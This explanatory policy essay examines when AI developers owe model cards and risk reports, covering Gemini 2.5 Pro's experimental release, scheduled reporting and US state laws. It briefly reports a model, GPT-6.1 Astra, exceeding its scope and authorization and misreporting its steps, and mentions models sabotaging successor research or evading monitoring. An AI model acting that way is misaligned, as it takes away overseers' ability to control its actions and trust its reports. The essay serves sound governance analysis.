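Croft's comparison also shows a limit of the consent argument. He imagined cars hitting pedestrians as well as failing their drivers. A driver who reads that the brakes are bad can choose not to drive, but a pedestrian has no such choice, and neither does the victim of a cyberattack. Consent is therefore a good reason to publish what affects users directly, such as a model's tendency to make things up, but the case for publishing dangerous-capability results has to rest mainly on exposure.

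Wachter made a comparison similar to Nolan and Kahn's, but her complaint was different. She said that if AI were "a car or a plane", nobody would accept rushing it to market and looking into safety later. Google says it tested before release, so her point depends on whether the card was late because the testing was late.

### Incentives

The developer chooses the label. If the label can postpone the model card, a company can delay the card simply by choosing that label, and it has most to gain from doing so when its results are bad. There is no evidence that Google held back its cybersecurity results because they were awkward, but a rule that depended on the label would have let it do so. OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model" raises the same problem, since OpenAI decided which of its models counted as frontier models.

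PauseAI UK's definition of deployment avoids this problem because it depends on public access, which outsiders can check by trying to use the model. Baroness Kidron said that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent".

Anonymous releases make the problem worse, because critics don't know whom to ask for a card. Z.ai had already tested GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha, and Netcraft lists similar releases by Xiaomi and Meituan. The Next Web calls this a legitimate way to benchmark a model, and it does let users judge the model without knowing whose it is. But a developer could include safety results in the listing and still remain anonymous.

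### Competition

Testing a model and writing up the results take time, so a company can launch sooner by skipping either. If it suffers no penalty, its rivals have less reason to wait, and each late card makes the next one easier to excuse. Bankston called this "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Lord Browne warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional. Wachter thought the pressure to be first had grown.

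Events in 2025 gave this case some support. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still published no safety report by late August. Kahn and Nolan also reported that OpenAI had changed its safety framework in April so that it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The change was about releasing models, not publishing safety information, but it made OpenAI's standards depend on what its competitors released.

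The race to the bottom has not simply continued since then. Google published model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro on launch day, then a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, its top model of autumn 2026. Its competitors include companies that publish far less. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had published safety results for that specific model, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately.

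The argument about competition therefore seems the weakest of the four as a prediction. Critics could reply that their complaints helped reverse the trend, which is plausible but hard to test.

### Burden, haste and help for attackers

Small developers may struggle to pay for the specialists that dangerous-capability tests require. But cost does not explain most of the missing results in China, since the nine companies include Alibaba and Tencent. Some much smaller companies do publish cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of 28, includes two each from Mistral and Thinking Machines. However, requiring a full card with every release would have meant 857 cards from those nine Chinese companies alone, and few of those models can have been near the frontier.

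A deadline might also produce rushed or empty documents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety-specific fields in the cards of 75.2% of them, often inside a general description. Long documents can be uninformative too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed Google's 217 pages but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also noticed that Google switched between two older models for comparison, so that Argon always came out ahead.

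Critics can answer that the deadline applies to the release, and the developer chooses the release date. A company whose card isn't ready can keep the model with selected testers for longer and still get feedback. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, and El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* adds that the company planned to gather testers' comments before opening the model to everyone. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, likewise ran a beta programme before it made Grok 4.5 public, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*.

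Requiring developers to finish the model card before release may also improve their decision about whether to release the model. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on sexual abuse imagery of children, argues that documenting safeguards gives developers a natural point to pause and assess them. However, the requirement makes the public wait longer for useful models. A short grace period for publishing the card after release would reduce that wait, but users would lack the card's information in the meantime.

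The same paper raises the most serious objection, that a card can show offenders which models have weak safeguards. Transformer noted that the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, opposed even a requirement to give adversarial testing results to the government, warning of "significant security risks".

The companies' own promises already allow them to withhold some results. The White House pledge covers dangerous-capability results only as far as they can be disclosed responsibly. Under the Seoul commitments, as Nolan and Kahn explain, a company may withhold details that would increase risk but should still share them with its home government. Developers can also prove that the withheld results exist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting tests, mentions cryptographic commitments, with which a developer publishes a kind of digital fingerprint of a private document. An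 auditor who is later shown the document can confirm that nobody has changed it.

This objection is mostly about what a card contains. Delaying disclosure protects people only if the developer uses the time to fix the weakness, and attackers can already use the model to look for the weakness themselves.

### A rule based on access and capability

The critics need a rule that covers Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without requiring a hundred-page model card for every small update. The White House pledge came close, since it applied to models that were both publicly released and more capable than the state of the art. But it would not cover a model slightly less capable than the best one, or one that was unremarkable overall but very good at hacking.

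None of the critics named here has set out a complete replacement. A rule that met their arguments might look like this:

1. The rule applies once people can use a model without the developer having selected them. The label and the price make no difference, and publishing the weights always counts.
2. The developer owes a full card on that day if it advertises the model as leading the field, if its tests put the model past an alert threshold, or if the model is clearly more capable than those it has already documented.
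3. For any other public version of a frontier developer's models, a short dated update is enough. It should identify the earlier card that still applies, explain what has changed and give new results on safety behavior.

Applied to four releases, the rule gives these results:

| Release | Who could use it | Capability | Due on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Anyone | Advertised as the leader; past the alert threshold for cyberattacks | Full card |
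| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Anyone | Much the same as in March on hacking tests | Short update, if a full March card exists |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Any developer | Behind o3 on many benchmarks | Short update comparing it with o3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, 2026 | Governments and trusted partners | As useful for attack as for defense, according to Google | No public card; private briefing |

Developers already write something like the short update. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for more on known limitations, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* compares the model's scores with those of earlier models.

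The new safety results matter because a version number doesn't reliably show what has changed. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, nominally a small step up from GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". It was also less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, but if it had released the model anyway, users would not have learned of the problem from a note that the model's capabilities had barely changed.

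Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is the hardest case in the table. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that Google restricts it because of what it can do, even though "Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, faster models. Anthropic also offered its Mythos model to only a small group of organizations in April 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The access condition exempts both models, which is reasonable while the developer can brief every user privately. But a company could keep adding partners until thousands of people had access, so the rule would probably need a cap on the number of users. Outsiders would also have to know when a model passed that cap, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found only seven developers that disclosed the stages of a release.

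A smaller version of the incentive problem also remains, because the developer still judges whether a model is "clearly more capable". The advertising condition helps because outsiders can check it. Transformer could conclude without inside information that the White House pledge covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google's launch post called the model state-of-the-art. A company could avoid the condition by advertising its model more modestly, but it would lose customers, whereas calling the model "experimental" does it very little harm.

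## The case for reporting risks on a schedule instead of at each release

Some people who follow AI safety closely think a developer should report every few months on the risks of all its models, including those it hasn't released. By the day a developer opens a model to everyone, its staff may have been using that model for months and may already have a stronger one. On this view, Google and its critics, who disagreed about what a developer owes the public on that day, both attach too much importance to it.

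### The exchange over the parliamentarians' letter

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had graded AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, made this case online in August 2025, while friends were sharing news of the British parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind. He wrote that publishing information about what models can do was good, but that public release was a bad time to do it, partly because most risk comes from internal deployment. He also doubted that Google had broken a promise and thought Meta and xAI were far worse than Google at publishing test results.

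Stein-Perlman expected a launch-day deadline to make developers rush their tests and force safety staff to set the wrong priorities, so he preferred a deadline of one month after release. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro well within a month, but its dangerous-capability results would have missed that deadline by three days.

Some evidence suggests that deadlines lead to worse tests, but it comes from a fixed schedule. Anthropic's safety framework originally required tests every three months. In a public log of changes to the framework, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said the extra time had produced better tests. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance). A company that isn't ready can postpone a launch, but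 postponing a scheduled report would break its own rule.

One commenter replied to Stein-Perlman that openness about internal use might be better, but openness about public releases was better than nothing. Critics had leverage there because Google had made promises about the models it released. The commenter warned that if nobody held Google to those promises, companies would learn that they could ignore their safety commitments. Another commenter argued that people naturally take a promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities to mean reporting in time to be useful, which suggests the day of release, and that a company should not benefit from that impression and later insist on the literal words.

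Stein-Perlman agreed that Google should have been clearer if it meant something else. He suggested it could have promised to publish within two months of release, or to test its most powerful model at least every four months instead of running one round of tests per model. After others pointed him to PauseAI's background paper and to Google's admission about the UK AI Security Institute, he apologized for criticizing the letter without reading everything. He kept his view of when reporting is most useful, but conceded that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5. He added that maybe he just didn't care much about those commitments.

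His claim that most risk comes from internal deployment is plausible for some dangers. Before a model is released, it can sabotage the research behind its successor, and a thief can steal its weights. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack usually has to wait for the release, and Google's most serious finding about Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned cyberattacks. Users also need information about a model when they start using it, and if a developer reported every four months, they could wait most of that time for it.

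### What developers could disclose about internal use

Stein-Perlman did not say what a report on internal deployment should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for developers to answer, drawn from earlier research on internal deployment and automated AI research and from what companies already publish in system cards. The list is reasoned, but no developer has tried it yet, and it is not known how much work answering the questions would take.

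The questions cover models used for "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Earlier researchers counted only models that a developer has not released publicly. Charnock and colleagues also include public models that the developer uses for this work. This seems right, because an error in training code can affect the next model whether or not the model that wrote the code is public.

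Some questions ask how internal models compare with public ones and how much of the company's computing they take up. Others ask how long the models work without human direction, which uses the company forbids, who has access, and whether staff have tried to get a model past the company's own monitoring. Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think bring large benefits at little cost:

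1. which worrying behaviors the developer monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
2. broadly, how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
3. what safeguards apply to internal models;
4. what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last question is probably the most useful, because its answer is a number that readers can track from one report to the next. A company could answer the other three in general terms without revealing much.

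Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. Competitors who learn that a developer has shifted much of its computing toward internal research could infer that it has a new model and speed up their own work. A detailed account of the monitoring could help an attacker, or the monitored model itself, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

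They acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to check any of it. People can at least try out a public model, but they have to take the developer's word about one they have never seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has begun to provide some outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report, which it published in May 2026.

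Charnock and colleagues also compare two ways to publish this information. A developer could add a section to each system card, which would be convenient and could focus on how internal models helped to build the released one. But the section would leave out work not tied to a particular release, such as ongoing research, and it would disappear if the company stopped publishing cards. A separate periodic report would cover everything, but the developer would have to set up a new reporting process.

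They prefer the separate report, and would have developers publish it after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if nothing changes sooner. This need not be a heavy burden, because under a proposal they cite from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the depth of each report would depend on how much the risk had changed. If little had changed since the last report, a company could mostly confirm its previous reasoning.

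### Schedules now in use

California already requires a form of scheduled risk reporting, although the public doesn't see the reports. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. The law separately requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model.

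Charnock and colleagues describe the quarterly summaries as confidential and note that New York's RAISE Act contains a similar requirement. They suggest that companies publish redacted versions, since most of the work is already done. Until companies do, the summaries may help the state notice a danger, but they can't help customers or outside researchers.

Anthropic has gone further in public. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer would act against the company's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, and Anthropic published it alongside a review by METR. Since February 2026, the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has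 released a model.

Each Risk Report describes the company's position as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every public model, and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, through automated research or misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic decides this itself, so it has some of the discretion that critics objected to in Google's "experimental" label. But the policy requires the report to include, at a minimum, any internal model doing large-scale research with full autonomy.

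Anthropic also has to compare its safeguards with those it described in its previous report and describe any noteworthy departures. Developers don't usually do this in a model card, which is written at launch and deals with what comes next. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

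Other developers have moved more slowly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to internal deployment. The index urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving staff wide access to a model.

### What a Risk Report and a model card each catch

Anthropic published a Risk Report on August 14, 2026, describing its position as of July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the most serious disclosure was a gap in the use of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around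 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate adversarial testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about.

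A model card could easily miss a fault like this, because the fault was in a platform rather than in any one model. It persisted while Anthropic released several versions of Claude, and each version's card could have accurately described classifiers that worked for ordinary customers without mentioning the fault.

Regular reporting did not catch the fault promptly either. The classifiers were still off when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, and the company later admitted that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In its August report, it corrected the February rating from "very low" to "low". That report came four months after the gap ended in April. A strict quarterly schedule would have required one by the end of May.

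The August report also described Model 2, an internal model that would not have had a model card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable released model. This strongly supports Stein-Perlman's view, because a rule based on public access would not have required Anthropic to disclose anything about Model 2.

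However, a scheduled report on an unreleased model may go out before testing is complete, because there is no launch to give the company a reason to finish. The Next Web also reports that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The evidence in the February report was already thin. METR pointed out in its review that Anthropic had judged its models' ability to automate research mainly from a survey of 16 staff.

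The system card for Mythos 5 shows what the public would lose if it had only periodic reports. In that card, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold for creating novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. Readers who relied on the Risk Reports would have waited about two months longer for an assessment of the model. Claude Opus 5 came out after July 15, so the August report did not have to cover it.

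The card also contained results on cyberattacks, which the Risk Report does not treat as one of its main threats. Mowshowitz found this odd. If Google had made the same choice, it would have left out the most important warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits. It also said that Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, handed over to Opus 4.8 when its classifiers detected such work. A security company choosing a model would need this information on the day of release.

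Mowshowitz was skeptical of periodic reports until he read this one. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic described, but he would not have expected the company to disclose them publicly. He still thought the month between the coverage date and publication was a long time at the current pace. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not, and he thought it should next time.

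Anthropic still reports at release as well as on a schedule. It publishes system cards, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April between the February and August reports, was a similar analysis of a single model, Mythos Preview. Publishing both kinds of document can also reduce repetition. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred readers to the August report for its reasons for raising its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", and added new test results on cyberattacks.

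## Whether an experimental label exempts a release under voluntary commitments and laws

None of the three voluntary commitments mentions experimental models or sets a deadline for publishing a model card. An experimental label therefore doesn't exempt a release from them, but a company accused of publishing late can say it never promised a specific date. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is less open to dispute because it requires a developer to publish by the time it deploys a model. Whether a release counts as deployment depends on why outsiders have access, whatever the developer calls it.

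SB 53 took effect nine months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the dispute over that model turned on the voluntary commitments.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The document doesn't define "release", but it lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among "currently released" models. None of their developers had published the weights, so a model can be released even if people can only use it on the developer's servers. Amazon was still offering Titan only in a limited preview in July 2023, so a company that signed the document would struggle to argue that a model isn't released until it is generally available.

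"Significant" is also undefined, and it leaves a developer more room to argue for an exemption. A company could say that an experimental version is too minor or too provisional to be significant. That would have been hard to argue for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google claimed led the field when it launched the model and soon made available to all its free users.

The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Nolan and Kahn took this to mean the frontier at the time of each release, which is the more natural reading, since the companies were making promises about future models. On that reading, a developer owes a report only when its model is more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4.1, which trails its own developer's best model, would not need one. But "current" could also mean July 2023, when the best models were the ones on the list.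 Nearly every frontier model since then would be in scope, including GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro is in scope on either reading if Google described it accurately.

The White House document sets no deadline for the report, though several passages suggest that it should come out around the time of release. The stated reason for publishing is that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. The reports are supposed to include results of adversarial testing done to judge the model's "fitness for deployment", and those results exist before deployment if the testing was done for that purpose. The introduction goes further by describing a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and counting publication of safety assessment results as part of that duty. However, the introduction is the government's summary, and the companies' promises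 are in the numbered list that follows.

The companies intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No such regulations were in force in the United States in March 2025. The position is less clear now that California has SB 53, because the document doesn't specify whether a state's rules are enough or whether one promise can lapse while the others continue. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not bias or the labeling of AI-generated images, which the White House commitments also cover. Keith (2026) reported on December 2, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that there was still no comprehensive federal law. The commitments therefore probably still apply, but a company could dispute that.

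### The G7 code of October 2023

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), which the policy database AGORA reproduces, calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". This wording is broader than the White House version. It omits the word "public", so a release to selected customers could count, and it covers "the most advanced" systems without requiring a new model to outperform all the others.

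The code is weaker in other respects. Governments wrote it as voluntary guidance, and nearly every action in it is something organizations "should" do. Organizations are to follow it "in line with a risk-based approach", so a developer could argue that a low-risk release needs only a brief report, or a later one. The code has no deadline for reports and does not define release or deployment.

The code suggests that reports include the results of red teaming used to evaluate a model's fitness for "moving beyond the development stage". Google could cite this phrase to argue that an experimental model is still in development, so its report isn't due yet. But the phrase comes from a list of examples of what a report might contain, and the duty to publish depends on there being a "significant release". It is also hard for a developer to explain why the public is already using a model if it hasn't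 yet decided whether the model is fit to leave development.

The code also undercuts one of Google's practical reasons for waiting, that a card for an unfinished model would soon be out of date. Developers are supposed to keep their reports "up-to-date", which implies that reports will change after publication. Reports are also supposed to be clear enough for users to interpret a model's output and use the model appropriately, and people who use a model before its report is published don't have that guidance.

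### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British parliamentarians based their complaint on the commitments from the AI summit in Seoul. Some press reports on the dispute date that summit to February 2024, but the British government first published the commitments on May 21, 2024, and added more companies in February 2025, according to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

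These commitments are mainly about safety frameworks and contain very little about model cards. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the only deadline is for publishing a framework, which the companies undertook to do "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", held in February 2025. The closest thing to a promise to publish model cards is in a list of existing good practices, where the companies affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The list doesn't tie these reports to a release or a particular model.

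The parliamentarians therefore cited a document that gives weak support to their complaint that Google's card was late. The White House commitments would have supported it better, because they include a promise of a report for each major release, but Google made them to another country's government.

The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but it doesn't define "deploy". The commitments mostly cover developing and deploying models, with no separate stage for experiments, so an experimental release has to fall under one or the other. As PauseAI UK argued, a model open to hundreds of millions of people fits much better under deployment. A company could still argue that it was developing the model with the public's help.

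#### Commitment I: assessing risks before deployment

In the first commitment, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". A company can keep this promise by doing the assessments, without publishing anything on the day it releases a model.

The meaning of "deploying" matters more here than anywhere else in the Seoul text. If the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a deployment, Google had to assess the model's risks before March 25. If deployment came only with general availability, Google had until June 17, and people could have used the model for twelve weeks before this part of the promise applied. The wider promise to assess risk across the lifecycle would still have covered the model, but it set no deadline for the assessment. Google didn't rely on the later date and maintained that it had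 tested the model before the March release. If that is true and the tests were adequate, it kept the commitment under either reading.

The text of this commitment doesn't support treating the UK AI Security Institute's late access as a breach. Companies "should also consider" the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", whether from independent evaluators, the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, or other bodies that governments deem appropriate. The signatory is Google, so the home government is that of the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. Google therefore made no promise in Seoul to give the British institute a model before releasing it.

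#### Commitment VIII: explaining who was involved

The eighth commitment is to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of a company's models. Under this wording, a company may involve no outsiders as long as it says so.

The critics' best argument from the Seoul text concerns disclosure of outside testing. Google didn't tell Fortune whether government institutes had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PauseAI called this an explicit violation. Google first described its outside testing in some detail in June, and didn't explain the British institute's part until August.

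Google could argue that the commitment covers its "AI models and systems" in general, so a standing description of how it works with outside testers might be enough, without a separate account for each model. It could also argue that the commitment has no deadline, since the only promise in the Seoul text that has one is the promise of a framework. The first argument is a reasonable defense for not naming testers, because the text lists kinds of outsider and doesn't require a company to identify them. It is weaker for governments, which are one of the kinds listed, because a general statement that Google sometimes works with government institutes would not have shown whether one had been involved with this model. By August, Google had probably explained enough to satisfy the commitment. Whether it was in breach until then depends on how long a company may take.

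The seventh commitment raises the same problem in a weaker form. Companies promised "public transparency" about how they carry out the first six, including the risk assessments, except where publishing would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Publishing nothing about the assessment of a major model would be hard to reconcile with that promise, but the text doesn't require a report of any particular form for each model.

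### Whether a company can break a promise that has no deadline

Google's strongest defense is that it missed no deadline, because the Seoul commitments set a date only for safety frameworks. This suggests that the drafters left the timing of other disclosures open on purpose. California's legislators later wrote "before, or concurrently with" into their law, and the earlier drafters could have used similar words. The companies also made these commitments voluntarily and might not have agreed to stricter ones.

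Taken literally, though, this defense would excuse any delay. A developer could publish its report after withdrawing the model and still claim to have kept its promise. There would be little point in a developer making such a promise or a government publicizing it.

The opposite reading is that a report on a release is due at release, which is close to what one commenter told Zach Stein-Perlman. Practice in 2023 supports this reading, since OpenAI published GPT-4's system card with the model a few months before the White House commitments. But following a practice doesn't commit a company to continuing it, and the text of the commitments doesn't contain the words "at release". If Google had published its card two days late, few people would have called that a breach.

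When a contract gives no date, English and American courts generally take a sensible middle position and require performance within a reasonable time, which depends on the promise's purpose. The voluntary commitments aren't contracts, and nobody has suggested that a court would enforce them as such, but this approach fits the White House text well because the text states the promise's purpose. That purpose is for users to understand the systems they use, and they start using a model on the day it comes out.

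On this approach, a delay of a few days is easy to defend, but a longer one needs a reason. Google said it ran its safety tests before the release, yet it took 34 days to publish the dangerous-capability results. The White House document specifically lists those results, subject to responsible disclosure, and Google never argued that publishing them would be dangerous. Google therefore seems to have fallen short of the White House commitment, though not by as much as some critics implied. The charge of lateness is much weaker under the Seoul commitments, because they included no clear promise to publish a report for each model.

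The experimental label adds little to Google's defense of its timing. At most, it supports the claim that the release wasn't "significant", or that the model hadn't been deployed. Google's other explanation, that it would publish a card at the production launch, depends on a condition that isn't in the White House text.

### What California means by "deploy"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an older one. A model card counts as the report if it contains the required information. There is no grace period, so a card published 22 days after deployment would be late.

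This duty to publish basic facts about a model applies to every developer above the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, which also send the state quarterly summaries, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can't get under the threshold by treating each update as a separate small model.

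A developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying", or combination with other software. The definition doesn't include the word "public", so access for one outside customer is enough, whether or not that customer pays. This is broader than the definition used by PauseAI UK, one of Google's critics, which depends on anyone online being able to use the model. A company would have to publish a report even for a model it offers only to governments and trusted partners, as Google does with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, if the model was trained with enough computing power.

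The exception applies to access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It plainly covers outside safety testers, government institutes and contractors who rate a model's answers. Public experiments are a harder case. Google's head of product for Gemini described experimental releases as a way to collect feedback and improve the model, and a company could argue that this counts as "developing" the model under the law.

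The argument would probably fail for a release like Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. The word "primary" requires comparing the purposes of a release, and Google had put the model in a consumer app, offered it to paying subscribers and Workspace customers, and promised prices for large-scale use. Most users wanted help with their own work. Companies also learn from users of their finished products, so if collecting feedback were enough, the exception could cover almost every launch. The law provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and the California Legislature listed timely and accurate information for the public among those purposes. A court following that instruction would be reluctant to read the exception broadly.

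The answer could be different for a real test program. A company might recruit people on condition that they report what they find, limit what else they can do with the model, and close the program after a few weeks. Evaluation would then be the main purpose even if the company recruited very many people, because the law puts no cap on how many outsiders can take part. A developer could also blur the line by adding a feedback form and testing terms to a product launch. The statute doesn't specify whose purpose counts, but its wording suggests the developer's purpose in giving access, which outsiders can judge only from how the developer behaves.

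Anonymous releases raise a separate legal problem because a transparency report must include the developer's website. A company that deployed a covered model under a false name, as Z.ai did with Ox Alpha, would therefore have to reveal its identity. Its best defense would be that the release was mainly an evaluation, which is easier to argue for an unnamed model on a testing site than for one that programmers are using to build products.

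The developer keeps some discretion over updates because the law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report, and it must comply with that framework. Google could set a threshold high enough that the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro wouldn't have needed a new report, but readers could at least see the threshold. A frontier developer with lower revenue doesn't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know which changes it considers substantial.

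California still has choices to make as it puts the law into practice, including which companies the policy should cover, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

Federal action could also limit state AI laws such as SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, including transparency about risk. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since proposed that stricter state laws should survive. SB 53 remains in force.

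### New York and Illinois

Two more states have copied California's approach, but neither state's law had taken effect by early December 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same computing threshold as California's law, the same trigger for a report and the same definition of "deploy", with the same exception. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". For experimental releases, the most important difference is that New York lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules implementing the act and consider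 additional publication requirements. That office could decide by regulation whether a public beta counts as evaluation, without waiting for a lawsuit.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, access doesn't count as deployment if its primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". The research must be on the model itself, so labeling a release a research preview isn't enough to exempt it. Access for an academic studying how the model deceives people would qualify. Access for a chemist using the same model to plan an experiment would not, nor would access for an ordinary user of a chatbot with "research" in its name.

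The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it isn't clear when developers must start publishing transparency reports. The sections on safety frameworks and audits both give 2028 as their starting date, but the clause on transparency reports has no date of its own. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 1, 2028 as the start of the reporting duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists the reports in a sentence that begins with the 2028 date, although the firm's summary applies that date only to frameworks and audits.

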